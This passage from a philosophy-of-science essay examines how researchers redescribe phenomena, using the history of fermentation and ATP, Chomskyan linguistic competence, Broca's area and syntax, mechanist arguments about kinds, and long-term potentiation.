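- C₃H₄O₃ (pyruvic acid) → C₂H₄O (acetaldehyde) + CO₂
- C₂H₄O (acetaldehyde) + 2 H → C₂H₅OH (alcohol)

The first reaction removes a carboxyl group, which leaves as carbon dioxide, and the second adds hydrogen to form alcohol. Neither reaction is itself a fermentation, and each produces only one of the two products that define the process.

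Bechtel's diagnosis fits researchers' tests better than it fits their theories. Harden's review includes a scheme that the chemist Adolf von Baeyer proposed in 1870, in which water repeatedly leaves the sugar molecule and rejoins it at a different place. This is an operation on groups of atoms, so 27 years before Buchner's discovery chemists could already describe steps that were not themselves fermentations. But the juice contained all the enzymes at once, and the easiest thing to measure was how much carbon dioxide came out at the end. Slator's question was also reasonable, because he was asking whether lactic acid could be an intermediate in the process, not claiming that it undergoes a miniature fermentation.

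Bechtel's broader concern is cognitive science. He thinks psychologists may be describing the parts of the mind in terms that apply only to the whole person when they divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, or treat the rules of grammar as steps in understanding a sentence.

### Where the energy goes

A complete list of the reactions from sugar to alcohol would not show what the yeast gains from them. Researchers learned this largely by studying muscle. Muscles turn sugar into lactic acid when they are short of oxygen, and until about 1920 most researchers treated this as a separate subject from alcoholic fermentation. In 1918 Otto Meyerhof found the coferment of yeast in animal tissue. In 1925 he extracted from muscle the enzymes that produce lactic acid. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of him, calls this extraction the turning point in working out the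 pathway. Lactic acid production in muscle and alcoholic fermentation turned out to share nearly all their reactions.

Most researchers believed that the formation of lactic acid directly powered a muscle's contraction. But a contracting muscle gave off more heat than the formation of lactic acid could supply. In 1929 Karl Lohmann, and independently Cyrus Fiske and Yellapragada Subbarow, isolated ATP, which releases a large amount of heat when it loses phosphate. Einar Lundsgaard then poisoned frog muscles so that they could not make lactic acid, and found that they could still contract for a while. As they contracted, they used up phosphocreatine, which also releases heat when it loses phosphate.

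In 1932 Meyerhof and Lohmann proposed that the breakdown of sugar supplies the energy to rebuild ATP. A year later Gustav Embden proposed that the intermediates between sugar and lactic acid carry phosphate groups, which made it easier to see how phosphate could pass from them to ATP. In 1937 Dorothy Needham noticed that muscle stored more phosphate per molecule of lactic acid than the known ATP-making step could account for. She predicted a second such step and, with a colleague, confirmed it. In 1941 Fritz Lipmann combined these results in a general account of how phosphate bonds carry energy around the cell.

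The gain in ATP takes only a little arithmetic. The cell spends 2 ATP to attach two phosphate groups to a molecule of glucose. It then splits the resulting sugar diphosphate in half, and each half yields 2 ATP on its way to becoming alcohol. The cell has spent 2 ATP and made 4, for a net gain of 2. ADP is ATP with one phosphate group missing, so the full equation is:

C₆H₁₂O₆ + 2 ADP + 2 phosphate → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂ + 2 ATP + 2 H₂O

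### Harden and Young's puzzle

This equation explains a result that had puzzled biochemists since the first decade of the century. When Harden and Young added phosphate to fermenting yeast juice, the rate of fermentation shot up and then fell back. The extra carbon dioxide matched the added phosphate, molecule for molecule. In one experiment with a dried yeast preparation, they expected 32.2 cubic centimeters of extra gas and got 29.8. The phosphate had meanwhile become attached to sugar. For every molecule of sugar that the juice turned into alcohol and carbon dioxide, it turned another into a sugar diphosphate:

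2 glucose + 2 phosphate → 2 alcohol + 2 CO₂ + 2 H₂O + sugar diphosphate

The equation was correct, but Harden and Young misunderstood the diphosphate's role. Because it fermented slowly when they added it to fresh juice, they concluded that it was a by-product. They thought that once the juice had used up its free phosphate, it could ferment only as fast as an enzyme released more from the diphosphate. In support, they added phosphate as fast as the juice consumed it. The juice then produced an average of 15 cubic centimeters of carbon dioxide every five minutes for over an hour, compared with 3 when they added none.

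The ATP arithmetic gives a different explanation. One molecule of glucose ferments and yields a net gain of 2 ATP. Living yeast would spend this ATP on growth and other work, but the juice has no growing to do, and it has lost most of the enzymes that would otherwise split ATP. It can still spend ATP on the first steps of the pathway, so the 2 ATP go into attaching phosphate to a second molecule of glucose:

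1. glucose + 2 ADP + 2 phosphate → 2 alcohol + 2 CO₂ + 2 ATP + 2 H₂O
2. glucose + 2 ATP → sugar diphosphate + 2 ADP

Adding the two lines cancels the ATP and ADP and leaves Harden and Young's equation, including the two molecules of water. Half the sugar becomes diphosphate because fermenting one molecule of glucose yields exactly enough ATP to add two phosphates to another.

The arithmetic also explains why the diphosphate fermented so slowly. Each molecule needs 4 ADP and 2 free phosphates to become alcohol. When glucose ferments, the first steps of the pathway produce some of that ADP by using ATP. Added diphosphate skips those steps, so the ADP runs out unless something else in the juice splits ATP. Slator's rule failed for this true intermediate because it assumed that each step needs only the product of the step before, whereas here an early step also supplies ADP that later steps need.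 *Some Highlights of the Early Period of Bioenergetics* reports that biochemists continued to doubt until 1936 that sugar phosphates were true intermediates, because the phosphates fermented slowly when added.

Later work on living cells fits this explanation. In *Cellobiose Consumption Uncouples Extracellular Glucose Sensing and Glucose Metabolism in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2017), biologists engineered yeast with a pump that constantly uses ATP. The cells' ATP fell by 66 percent and their sugar diphosphate by 93 percent. Bechtel, in *Biological Mechanisms*, describes the opposite problem in a mutant yeast that lacks the normal inhibition of the pathway's first steps. It keeps using ATP to make sugar phosphates as long as it has any, and it fails to grow even with plenty of glucose.

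### What biochemists redescribed, and why

When biochemists replaced zymase with a chain of a dozen enzymes, their description of the phenomenon stayed the same, and everything that had counted as fermentation still did. They had moved from simple to complex localization and redescribed the component operations as reactions on molecular groups. Zymase's failure to ferment sugar by itself was a good reason to look for more parts, but biochemists needed organic chemistry and many further experiments to find out what those parts did.

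The energy account changed the description of the phenomenon. Arsenate, which is chemically similar to phosphate, can replace it at one step of the pathway. The juice then still turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, but it does not make the 2 ATP it normally would at that step, so its net gain of ATP is zero. This is fermentation if fermentation is a chemical conversion, but not if it is a way of capturing energy. Muscle is the reverse case. It turns glucose into lactic acid without making alcohol or carbon dioxide, but gains the same 2 ATP.

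Lavoisier's description was incomplete, but not false in the way "one gene, one character" was. A brewer can still use his equation to predict how much alcohol a vat will produce and ignore ATP. Biochemists added what the cell gains to the description of what happens to the sugar, which let them treat yeast and muscle as doing much the same thing.

Bechtel uses metabolism as an example of reconstituting a phenomenon. He writes that researchers at first thought metabolism was for producing heat, and recognized only after Lohmann's discovery of ATP that it converts the energy in food into a form that other processes can use. For fermentation, "only after" is too strong. Pasteur proposed in 1875 that yeast without air lives on the energy it gets from breaking down sugar, and von Euler's *Fermentation of sugars and fermentative enzymes* (1930) described the breakdown of sugar as a source of energy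 for the cell's life and growth before anyone had worked out what ATP does. The discoveries about ATP made this general idea more precise by giving researchers an amount they could measure and a series of steps they could test.

Some failures did help, as when muscle researchers learned from the missing heat that they had overlooked a source of energy, and roughly how large it was. In 1927 Meyerhof and Lohmann suggested phosphocreatine as the source, but they withdrew the idea because they could not find what would supply the energy to rebuild it. They needed ATP to explain that. Harden and Young's result is stronger evidence that failure alone was not enough to change the description of fermentation. By 1908 they knew that, contrary to what Lavoisier's description implied, yeast juice did not simply turn sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and they had the exact proportions. For more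 than twenty years biochemists explained the discrepancy as a side reaction and kept the old description.

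## Linguistic competence: from mental operations to a body of knowledge

In linguistics, competence is what a speaker knows about a language, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge to talk and understand. The American linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction central to the study of grammar. An English speaker can put one clause inside another, as in "The mouse the cat bit ran away," and can apply the same rule again to get "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran away." Most people can't follow the second sentence until they work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse ran away. A linguist who studies competence counts it as an English sentence and attributes the difficulty to limited memory. Someone who describes knowing English as being able to produce and understand sentences in real time would not count it.

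The two descriptions disagree about particular cases, so moving from one to the other is a redescription. The dates do not fit a tidy history in which psychologists looked for the operations of grammar in the mind and failed to find them, and linguists then decided that a grammar describes knowledge.

### A distinction older than the experiments

In the early 1950s, many psychologists hoped to explain speech as a chain in which each word depends on the few words before it. The psychologist George Miller wrote in 1951 that speakers build sentences from patterns rarely longer than ten words, as Fortis recounts in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics* (2023). Such chains cannot easily account for a word like "either," which needs an "or" that can come after any number of other words. By 1960 Miller had abandoned this explanation. He and two colleagues credited speakers with a capacity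 for infinitely many sentences, which they distinguished from limits such as memory.

Chomsky contrasted a speaker's "internalized grammar" with actual behavior as early as 1959, and Fortis dates the terms competence and performance to 1963. Psychologists had not yet begun timing people to see whether they used grammatical rules one by one, so if a failure prompted the distinction, it was the failure of chain models.

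### Counting transformations

In Chomsky's grammar of the mid-1960s, each sentence has a deep structure, which specifies who did what to whom, and a surface structure, which specifies the word order. Transformations are rules that turn the deep structure into the surface structure. "The girl fed the cat" needs very few. The passive transformation turns it into "The cat was fed by the girl." In an earlier version of the theory, another transformation produced the negative, "The girl did not feed the cat," and "The cat was not fed by the girl" required both.

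Miller and Chomsky suggested in 1963 that these rules might show up in how people perform. A listener might recover the deep structure by undoing the transformations one at a time. If undoing a passive took a second and undoing a negative took half a second, a passive negative sentence would take a second and a half longer to understand than a plain one. Psychologists call this idea the derivational theory of complexity.

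The first results fit it well. In 1964 Miller and McKean timed people as they changed sentences from one form into another. Making a sentence passive took about as long whether or not the sentence was negative, and making a sentence both passive and negative took about as long as the times for the two changes added together. A year later, Savin and Perchonock asked people to remember a sentence along with a list of unrelated words. The more transformations the sentence had, the fewer of the words people could recall.

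Both results were weaker than they looked. Miller and McKean had told people to transform the sentences, so they showed that people can make these changes one after another when asked, not that listeners make them to understand a sentence. Passive and negative sentences also tend to be longer than plain ones, and the extra length alone might take up more memory.

Contrary results soon followed. In 1966 Dan Slobin asked people whether sentences correctly described pictures. Some were reversible passives, such as "The boy was hit by the girl," in which either child could have hit the other, and some were nonreversible, such as "The flowers are being watered by the girl," in which only the girl could be watering. People took longer to judge reversible passives than active sentences, but they judged nonreversible passives as quickly as active ones. Both kinds of passive involve the same transformation,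 so if undoing it took time, both should have been slower than active sentences.

Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett found a case that contradicted the prediction that sentences with more transformations are harder to understand. The grammar derived "the tired soldier" from something like "the soldier who was tired," so every adjective added transformations. Yet people found "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed" easier than the same sentence without "first" and "tired." The adjectives presumably helped them work out which noun went with which verb.

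Negative sentences caused a different problem. People who are shown a picture of a dog typically take longer to agree that "This is not a cat" is true than to reject "This is not a dog" as false. The two sentences involve the same transformations, so psychologists had to add a separate account of how people decide whether a sentence is true.

It was also unclear how many transformations a sentence had. Critics objected that Miller and McKean had miscounted, because "did not feed" requires an extra rule that inserts "did." The theory's predictions could also change between an experiment and its publication. Chomsky then revised the theory so that the negative was already present in the deep structure. Fortis explains that this made the 1964 results defensible again, but as a measure of the complexity of deep structures rather than the number of transformations people carry out.

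### Keeping the structures and dropping the operations

In their 1974 textbook *The Psychology of Language*, Fodor, Thomas Bever and Garrett reviewed this work. They judged that experiments supported the structures that the grammar assigns to sentences. For example, people who hear a click in the middle of a sentence tend to report it as closer to a clause boundary than it was, so they evidently divide sentences into clauses. But the experiments did not support transformations as steps in understanding, and the three concluded that "the grammar is probably not concretely realized in a perceptual model."

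They proposed that listeners use shortcuts instead of transformations. Bever had described one such shortcut, which is to take the first noun as the actor, the verb as the action and the next noun as the thing acted on. This gives the wrong answer for "The boy was hit by the girl," and the listener has to correct it. When a sentence is about a girl watering flowers, the listener already knows which of them does the watering. Shortcuts therefore explain Slobin's results naturally.

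If people understand sentences by shortcuts, it is also hard to see how they use their knowledge of grammar. Fodor, Bever and Garrett suggested that people might fall back on the grammar when the shortcuts fail, or that a child might learn the grammar first and then use it to derive a faster procedure for recognizing sentences.

The second answer resembles Chomsky's own view, which can be explained by an analogy with arithmetic. A multiplication table gives the product of 7 and 8 as 56. One calculator might get this answer by adding 7 eight times, and another by looking it up. The table is correct for both, but we can't use it to predict how long either will take. Chomsky wrote in 1965 that when linguists derive a sentence in a grammar, "we say nothing about how the speaker or hearer might proceed." On this view, the grammar specifies which sentences belong to the language and what structure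 each has, and psychologists have to find out how people arrive at that structure.

A grammar written as a series of steps encourages readers to treat it as a description of mental operations, but linguists can also write grammars without steps. Hunter (2019) contrasts derivational theories, which build a sentence by a procedure, with representational theories, which only list the constraints that a well-formed sentence must satisfy. A list of constraints has no steps that a psychologist could count and compare with reaction times.

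### The case for a different processor

The timing experiments tested more than the grammar. Berwick and Weinberg (1983), in *The role of grammars in models of language use*, divide the derivational theory of complexity into three assumptions:

- Transformational grammar is the right theory of the language.
- Each rule or type of rule in the grammar corresponds to an operation that the listener performs.
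- The listener performs these operations one at a time, and each takes a fixed amount of time.

Fodor, Bever and Garrett gave up the second assumption, at least for transformations, while the linguist Joan Bresnan gave up the first. In 1978 she proposed a grammar without a passive transformation, in which the mental dictionary stores a separate pattern for passive verbs. A listener looks up one pattern for "fed" and another for "was fed," and both lookups take the same amount of time.

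Berwick and Weinberg kept both the grammar and its close match with processing, and changed the third assumption. They adapted a computer program by Mitchell Marcus that analyzes sentences while looking at only a few words or phrases at a time. Their version builds the surface structure and the deep structure side by side. It works through their example "The eggplant was kissed" as follows:

1. It places "the eggplant" in the surface structure as the subject. Kissing requires a living subject, so it does not do the same in the deep structure, and holds the phrase back.
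2. It recognizes "was kissed" as passive, and so as missing an object.
3. It attaches the verb and puts "the eggplant" in the object position at the same moment.

At the last stage of a passive sentence, a program that worked strictly in sequence would need three operations (attaching the verb, finding the displaced phrase, and moving it), where an active sentence needs one. Because this program does all three at the same time, the passive takes no longer than the active. "The boy was kissed" needs an extra step because a boy can kiss, so the program wrongly makes "the boy" the subject in the deep structure and then has to retrieve it. The program matches Slobin's results while still using the transformation. Doing the three operations at once takes more computing machinery, but not more time.

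This program shows that Slobin's results did not refute transformations as mental operations. It is much weaker evidence that people understand sentences in this way, because a theorist can adjust it to fit either Slobin's results or conflicting ones. Kenneth Forster and Ilmar Olbrei had meanwhile found that passives do take longer than actives, and that reversibility makes no difference once the sentences are equally plausible. Berwick and Weinberg took no position on who was right, but explained that their program would fit Forster and Olbrei's results if it lacked the information that kissing requires a living subject, since every passive would then need the extra step.

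Berwick and Weinberg largely accept this. They conclude that researchers can't use reaction times to choose between grammars until they have independent evidence about what the human processor can do. But their program makes one riskier prediction. The missing object of a passive is always close to the verb, whereas in a question such as "What did John sing?" the distance between "what" and its place after "sing" can grow without limit. The program can't combine operations over such distances, so these sentences should take longer to process as the distance grows.

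### Did the failure produce the redescription?

Chomsky distinguished knowledge of language from its use before any experiment on transformations had given supportive or contrary results, so the later failure can't have led him to the distinction. But the failure did change how linguists and psychologists used it.

In 1963 Miller and Chomsky wrote that a match between performance and the number and complexity of transformations would strengthen the psychological plausibility of their model. A mismatch therefore had to make the model at least slightly less plausible. Suppose a linguist at the time was 80 percent sure of the grammar, 50 percent sure that listeners carry out its rules, and 50 percent sure that they do so one at a time. By the same reasoning as for Lashley's search, the chance of a mismatch is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.8. A mismatch raises the probability that the grammar is wrong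 only from 20 to 25 percent, and the probability that listeners do not carry out its rules from 50 to about 63 percent.

This linguist could reasonably keep the grammar and doubt that listeners carry out its rules, which is roughly what Fodor, Bever and Garrett did, but she would still have to accept that the experiments had some bearing on the grammar. Fodor and Garrett came close to denying this in 1966, before most of the contrary results were in, when they wrote that the linguistic evidence for the structures was so strong that they could hardly imagine an experiment overturning them.

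Fortis argues that Chomsky's later position was probably a way of protecting linguistics from psychology. In 1980 Chomsky rejected the idea that reaction times bear on whether a grammar is "psychologically real" in a way that speakers' judgments do not. He wrote that all evidence is just evidence, and that the best kind depends on the state of the field. Fortis replies that this lets linguists keep claiming to describe the mind without meeting the standards of experimental psychologists. The psychologist Judith Greene had warned in 1972 that linguists could count welcome data as evidence about the structure of language and attribute awkward data to performance.

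Greene's worry is fair, but competence was more than a label, because linguists can test a grammar by asking speakers whether the sentences it allows are acceptable, and they have often given up rules as a result. Baggio, van Lambalgen and Hagoort identify this reliance on intuitions and the competence-performance distinction as the two foremost assumptions of linguistic method. The two assumptions support each other. Intuitions provide a test of the description of competence that does not depend on timing, much as biochemists could test "one gene, one enzyme" by measuring enzymes. But the linguists' test is less independent, because they can attribute a judgment that conflicts with the grammar to performance, as with the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog.

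"A body of knowledge" can mean a description of which sentences belong to the language. Such a description characterizes the phenomenon and leaves the mechanism open. Abrahamsen and Bechtel propose treating the English past tense this way in *Phenomena and Mechanisms*. The rule "add -ed" may be a good description of what speakers do with regular verbs, even if a network of simple units that contains no such rule produces their behavior. This fits Bechtel's complaint that psychologists describe the parts of the mind in terms that suit only the whole person.

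Chomsky makes the stronger claim that speakers have this knowledge in their heads and use it. That claim is about part of a mechanism, so evidence about processing bears on it, even if the evidence from the 1960s was weak. A linguist who defends it by pointing out that grammars only say which sentences are well formed has gone back to the weaker claim. In either sense, an account of competence does not explain how people understand a sentence in the second or two they have for it, which the timing experiments investigated.

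### Broca's area: from speech to syntax

The search for a place in the brain that handles language began with patients. In the 1860s, Paul Broca based his claim to have found one on two patients, whom Desai describes in *Cognitive neuroscience of language*. One could say only the syllable "tan," and the other could say only five syllables. Broca judged that both understood speech well, and after they died he found damage centered on the same part of the left frontal lobe. For about a century, most neurologists described Broca's aphasia as a disorder of producing speech. Patients with it speak slowly and with effort, and leave out words such as "the" and "is."

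Ordinary conversation is a poor test of whether someone understands grammar, because a person who catches only "apple," "boy" and "eat" will know who is eating what. In 1976 Alfonso Caramazza and Edgar Zurif tested comprehension with and without this kind of help. They read sentences to patients with different types of aphasia and asked them to choose the matching picture from two. Some sentences had only one sensible reading, such as "The apple that the boy is eating is red." Others were reversible, such as "The girl that the boy is chasing is tall," and the wrong picture could show the girl chasing the boy.

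Patients with Broca's aphasia chose the right picture about 90 percent of the time when the meaning of the words was enough to identify it. On reversible sentences they scored close to 50 percent, the same as guessing. They knew the words and could match sentences to pictures, so their problem seemed to be using grammar to work out who did what.

This dissociation within comprehension suggested that the speech and comprehension problems had a common source in syntax, the part of grammar that governs how words combine. In 1980 Rita Berndt and Caramazza proposed, in *A redefinition of the syndrome of Broca's aphasia*, that the patients had a central fault in analyzing syntax and a separate difficulty in articulating speech. A patient who struggled to speak but understood every sentence had been a standard case of Broca's aphasia under the old description, but had only the articulation problem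 under the new one.

Neurologists had already found a part in this case, and had changed their minds about what it did. Later brain imaging seemed to support their new view, because Broca's area was more active when healthy people dealt with difficult syntax than with easy syntax. But in Caramazza and Zurif's experiment, patients with conduction aphasia, who speak fluently but have great trouble repeating what they hear, made the same pattern of errors as patients with Broca's aphasia, even though their damage usually lies farther back in the brain. The experiment was therefore good evidence that some patients had a problem with syntax, but much weaker evidence that Broca's area was where the brain processed it.

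### Patients who could still judge grammar

If these patients had lost their syntax, they should not have been able to tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. In 1983 Marcia Linebarger, Myrna Schwartz and Eleanor Saffran tested this with four patients who left grammatical words out of their speech and did badly on reversible sentences. The patients heard several hundred sentences and said whether each was good English. The bad sentences broke ten kinds of rule. Some contained a phrase that had no place in the sentence, as in "How many birds did you see the squirrels?"

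The patients did far better than chance on most of the ten kinds, even when spotting the error required connecting words some distance apart. They did worst with sentences such as "The girl fell down, didn't it?", where they had to check that a pronoun matched an earlier noun. So they could detect a good deal of grammatical structure that they seemed unable to use when picking a picture.

Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran suggested two explanations. Patients might work out a sentence's structure but fail to get from it to the meaning, so that they know "the boy" is the subject but not that this makes him the one chasing. Or they might have too little capacity to handle structure and meaning at once, and be able to judge grammar because that task lets them neglect meaning. On both accounts the patients still know at least most of English grammar but have trouble using it. This is close to Chomsky's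 distinction, but here researchers reached it through an experiment that could have had a different result.

The result is a single dissociation, and judging a sentence may be easier than interpreting it, since a patient might notice that something sounds wrong without analyzing the whole sentence. Even so, a complete loss of syntax could not explain the result. In the same year, Gabriele Miceli and colleagues described Italian patients who left grammatical words out of their speech but had no trouble understanding. A single central fault in syntax should have affected both speech and comprehension, so "the syntax deficit" now looked like a lumping error, in which distinct deficits are treated as one.

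The evidence for the location also weakened. According to *What has happened to the “Classic model”?*, a university lecture using figures from the neuroscientist Nina Dronkers, only 50 to 60 percent of people with damage to Broca's area have lasting Broca's aphasia, and about 15 percent of people with lasting Broca's aphasia have no damage there. Broca had preserved his first patient's brain without cutting it open. When Dronkers and her colleagues scanned it, they found damage through much of the left hemisphere, including deep structures.

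Tremblay and Dick (2016), in *Broca and Wernicke are dead, or moving past the classic model*, argue that neither Broca's area nor Wernicke's area, a region farther back that textbooks link to comprehension, has a consistent anatomical definition. Two laboratories that disagree about what Broca's area does may therefore be studying different tissue. In their survey of 159 people, mostly language researchers with doctorates, none of the definitions offered for Wernicke's area got more than 30 percent of the votes. Only 2 percent thought the classic model built on the two areas was the best theory available, though 47 percent found it outdated but still useful as a rough guide.

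### Is any area selective for syntax?

Since then the search has widened from Broca's area to a network of frontal and temporal areas that respond to language. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues argued in 2020 that no area in this network is selective for syntax. Areas that respond more to complex sentences than to simple ones also respond more to real words than to invented ones such as "tevill." They respond to word meanings at least as strongly as to syntax.

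Fedorenko's group ran three experiments with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each compared a change or violation in grammar with one in the words. In the first, some sentences contained words that produced an odd meaning, as in "Although his ears were damaged... the man could still cook." In the second, some sentences kept the structure of the previous one but changed the words, as when "The striker cited the chief" followed "The protestor quoted the leader." In the third, changing one word could change the meaning, as when "misled" replaced "flattered" in "The scientist flattered David." The group found no brain areas that responded to syntax but not to words, and concluded that the mind probably does not process syntax separately from the meanings of individual words.

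Matchin (2023), in *Lexico-semantics obscures lexical syntax*, objects that the experiments never separated syntax from word meaning. Words have grammatical properties as well as meanings. For instance, "cite" needs an object, while "sleep" does not take one. An area devoted to syntax should therefore respond more to real words than to invented ones, and should also respond when one word replaces another. He also points out that Fedorenko's group did find one preference for syntax in the second experiment, in the back of the temporal lobe, when they chose the areas to study with a task more sensitive to syntax.

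How much this objection weakens the results depends on what counts as syntax. "Flattered" and "misled" are both past-tense verbs that take an object, so swapping them doesn't change the structure of the sentence. If syntax concerns only categories and their arrangement, the third experiment hardly changed it. Matchin draws on a theory in which each word is itself a syntactic unit, so any new word is a syntactic change. Someone who accepts that theory can dismiss all three experiments, but will find it hard to describe any experiment using words that would separate syntax from meaning.

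Matchin bases his own proposal on evidence from people with brain damage. In 2020, he and Gregory Hickok proposed that the back of the temporal lobe builds the hierarchical structure of sentences, and that part of Broca's area helps put words in order for speech. Several studies since 2017 have linked trouble understanding syntax to damage toward the back of the temporal lobe and in the neighboring parietal lobe. Damage to frontal areas, including Broca's, is more often associated with leaving grammatical words out of speech. Matchin argues that damage is better evidence of cause than brain activity is, because an area can be active during a task without contributing to it. He is right, but the problem of Richard Gregory's radio remains. A person without this tissue has trouble with syntax, but the tissue may do something more general that syntax depends on.

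Matchin adds that Chomsky's theory of syntax would survive even if no brain area were selective for syntax. The brain might handle syntax through a particular pattern of connections between areas, and linguistic theories do not predict how much tissue syntax should occupy. This defense is reasonable, but if the theory does not predict a syntactic area, then finding one at the back of the temporal lobe would do little to support it.

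In 2024 Cory Shain, Fedorenko and colleagues made the claim more precise. They located the language areas separately in each participant, since the positions vary from person to person. They found sensitivity to both sentence structure and word meaning throughout the network, with differences of degree between areas. This kind of imaging can't rule out a finer division, because each small cube of tissue a scanner measures contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and two groups with different functions could share a cube.

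Tamar Regev, Fedorenko and colleagues took closer measurements in the same year, using electrodes in the brains of people awaiting surgery for epilepsy. They did find groups of neurons that behaved differently from one another. The groups seemed to differ in how many words they processed at a time, with spans of about one, four and six words. They did not divide into syntax and meaning, and they lay largely intermixed across the network. If this holds up, the system may have parts after all, and researchers may have failed to find a part for syntax because the brain divides the work differently than they had assumed.

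A fair test of that possibility would have to vary syntax and meaning separately. Matchin recommends experiments that vary the richness of a sentence's concepts while keeping its grammatical complexity constant, and experiments that do the reverse. A brain area that responded only to the changes in grammar would be strong evidence for his view.

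## Can a mechanism justify changing the description of what it explains?

Suppose the experiments Matchin recommends showed that one brain area handles syntax and another handles the meanings of words. Some psychologists and many philosophers would then say that understanding a sentence is really two phenomena. Others would ask why a fact about brain tissue should change the description of what listeners do, since listeners would be following conversations exactly as before.

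### The argument from mechanisms

Philosophers who hold that scientists explain phenomena by finding their mechanisms call themselves mechanists. They include Bechtel and Richardson, and Craver and Darden, who wrote in 2013 that researchers may redescribe a phenomenon, or discard it, as they learn more about the mechanisms behind it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Each phenomenon has one mechanism.
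2. Researchers find that something they had described as one phenomenon has two mechanisms, or that two phenomena share one.
3. When descriptions and mechanisms don't match, researchers should change the descriptions.

Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, describes a strict rule he calls "No Dissociable Realization," under which anything with two distinct mechanisms is really two kinds of thing. He reports that neuroscientists commonly assume this rule but rarely state it. His main example is the splitting of memory into separate kinds after H.M.'s surgery.

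The rule is attractive because lumping different things together makes generalizing risky. Jewelers sell two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, as jade. If a geologist measures the density of fifty pieces of jade and all fifty happen to be jadeite, she has learned nothing about nephrite, though she may be tempted to apply her result to both because they share a name. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used jade to argue that psychological kinds might have the same problem. *Emergence Unscathed* recounts, and then disputes, his 1992 conclusion that a psychological kind is not a proper scientific kind if many different physical states can produce it.

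### Different mechanisms for the same job

Kim was responding to a popular view in the philosophy of mind that very different mechanisms can do the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* uses the example of pain, which might depend on brain states in mammals, electronic states in a suitably programmed computer, and states of green slime in an extraterrestrial. A pendulum clock and a spring-driven watch also regulate themselves differently, but someone who wants to catch a train can treat both as timekeepers.

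*Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena* (Colaço 2020) gives a practical reason for describing two mechanisms as one phenomenon when they start under the same conditions and do the same thing. Researchers describe phenomena to theorize about them and control them, and both require knowing what brings a phenomenon about and what effects it has. Describing the two mechanisms as separate phenomena would hide a useful generalization.

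A mechanist could answer that different mechanisms nearly always behave differently under some conditions. On a rolling ship, for instance, a pendulum clock loses time much more easily than a watch. But a sailor could discover this by taking both to sea, without opening either, and on land the difference in mechanism doesn't matter. So "one phenomenon, one mechanism" is false as a general rule, and works better as a warning that two things that look alike may behave differently under conditions nobody has tried.

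### Counting mechanisms

Researchers can compare the number of phenomena with the number of mechanisms only if they can count mechanisms. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that the count depends partly on people's interests. No two people have identical hippocampi, because the number of cells and the connections between them vary. A neuroscientist who treated every difference as important would count a separate memory mechanism for each person, while one who ignored all of them might miss real varieties. How much detail a neuroscientist should include depends on what the result is for.

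A researcher also has to decide which mechanism to look at. Late-stage syphilis can damage the aorta in one patient and the brain in another. These patients have the same disease if doctors classify it by the infection that caused the damage, but not if they classify it by how the damage harms the patient. Physicians made a similar choice after Koch discovered the tuberculosis bacterium, when they merged consumption and scrofula by classifying them by the bacterium rather than the organ it attacked.

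Once a researcher has chosen which differences matter to her, the facts determine whether two samples differ in those ways, so her choice doesn't invent the mechanisms. But she can't settle a dispute about how many phenomena there are by counting mechanisms if her opponent counts them at a different level of detail.

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, show how this can lead psychologists to reason in a circle. One of their examples is response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action one was about to take. In one test, people press a key when they see a face unless a stop signal appears. In another, the Simon task, they press a button on the left when something appears on the right, and they are slower because they had started to respond on the right. Psychologists use both tests to measure response inhibition, but the Simon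 task may also measure how people choose between responses.

A researcher could test whether the tests measure the same ability by checking whether they involve the same brain mechanism. But some of the brain activity will differ, and to decide whether the differences matter, she needs to know what response inhibition is and how each test brings it out, which is what she was trying to learn. Francken and colleagues compare this problem to the study of temperature, where scientists needed thermometers to study temperature but had to understand it to build good ones. They still expect psychologists to make progress by repeatedly correcting both their list of abilities and their list of mechanisms.

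### Suspending judgment

Colaço accepts that interests affect how scientists describe phenomena. He mainly objects to the idea that a mismatch should lead researchers to change their description. He distinguishes rejecting a description, which leads researchers to look for a new one, from suspending judgment about it, which leads them to run more tests on the old one.

According to Colaço, discovering two mechanisms is usually a reason only to suspend judgment. The two might start under the same conditions and have the same effects, in which case the description was right. Even if the description is wrong, researchers can't tell what to replace it with just from knowing that there are two mechanisms. To justify a new description, they need evidence about the phenomenon's features and conditions. They might find that the phenomenon occurs under conditions that the description rules out, or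 that the conditions it specifies produce something else.

### Long-term potentiation

Colaço bases his argument on the history of long-term potentiation, or LTP, in which a burst of activity lastingly strengthens a connection between nerve cells. Nerve cells meet at synapses, where one cell releases a chemical such as glutamate and the other responds. In 1966 the Norwegian physiologist Terje Lømo sent rapid bursts of electrical pulses, 100 per second, into fibers leading to part of the hippocampus in anesthetized rabbits. Afterward, the cells there responded more strongly and more quickly to a single pulse than before. Neuroscientists took an interest because the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in the 1940s that learning strengthens the connections between cells that are active together.

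Lømo and Timothy Bliss published a fuller account in 1973. Sullivan reports in *Long-term potentiation* that the electrical response at the synapses changed in 43 percent of their experiments, the size of the signal when the cells fired in 40 percent, and the delay before the cells fired in 57 percent. All three changed together in only 29 percent. Bliss and Lømo concluded that two independent mechanisms were responsible, one that made transmission across the synapse more efficient and one that made the receiving cells easier to excite. They still introduced LTP as one phenomenon, so they can't have been following the rule that two mechanisms mean two phenomena.

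In the same year, Bliss and Tony Gardner-Medwin produced LTP in unanesthetized rabbits and extended the description to cover animals in roughly normal conditions. Colaço points out that they changed the description without trying to find a mechanism.

Researchers found the first mismatch when they worked out the chemistry. In the part of the hippocampus they studied most, LTP depends on the NMDA receptor, a molecule on the receiving cell that opens only if glutamate reaches it while the cell is already active. When it opens, it sets off reactions that bring more AMPA receptors, which produce most of the cell's ordinary response to glutamate, to the synapse. Researchers call this early-phase LTP. If the stimulation continues, the cell also makes new AMPA receptors, which is called late-phase LTP. The two processes don't always occur together.

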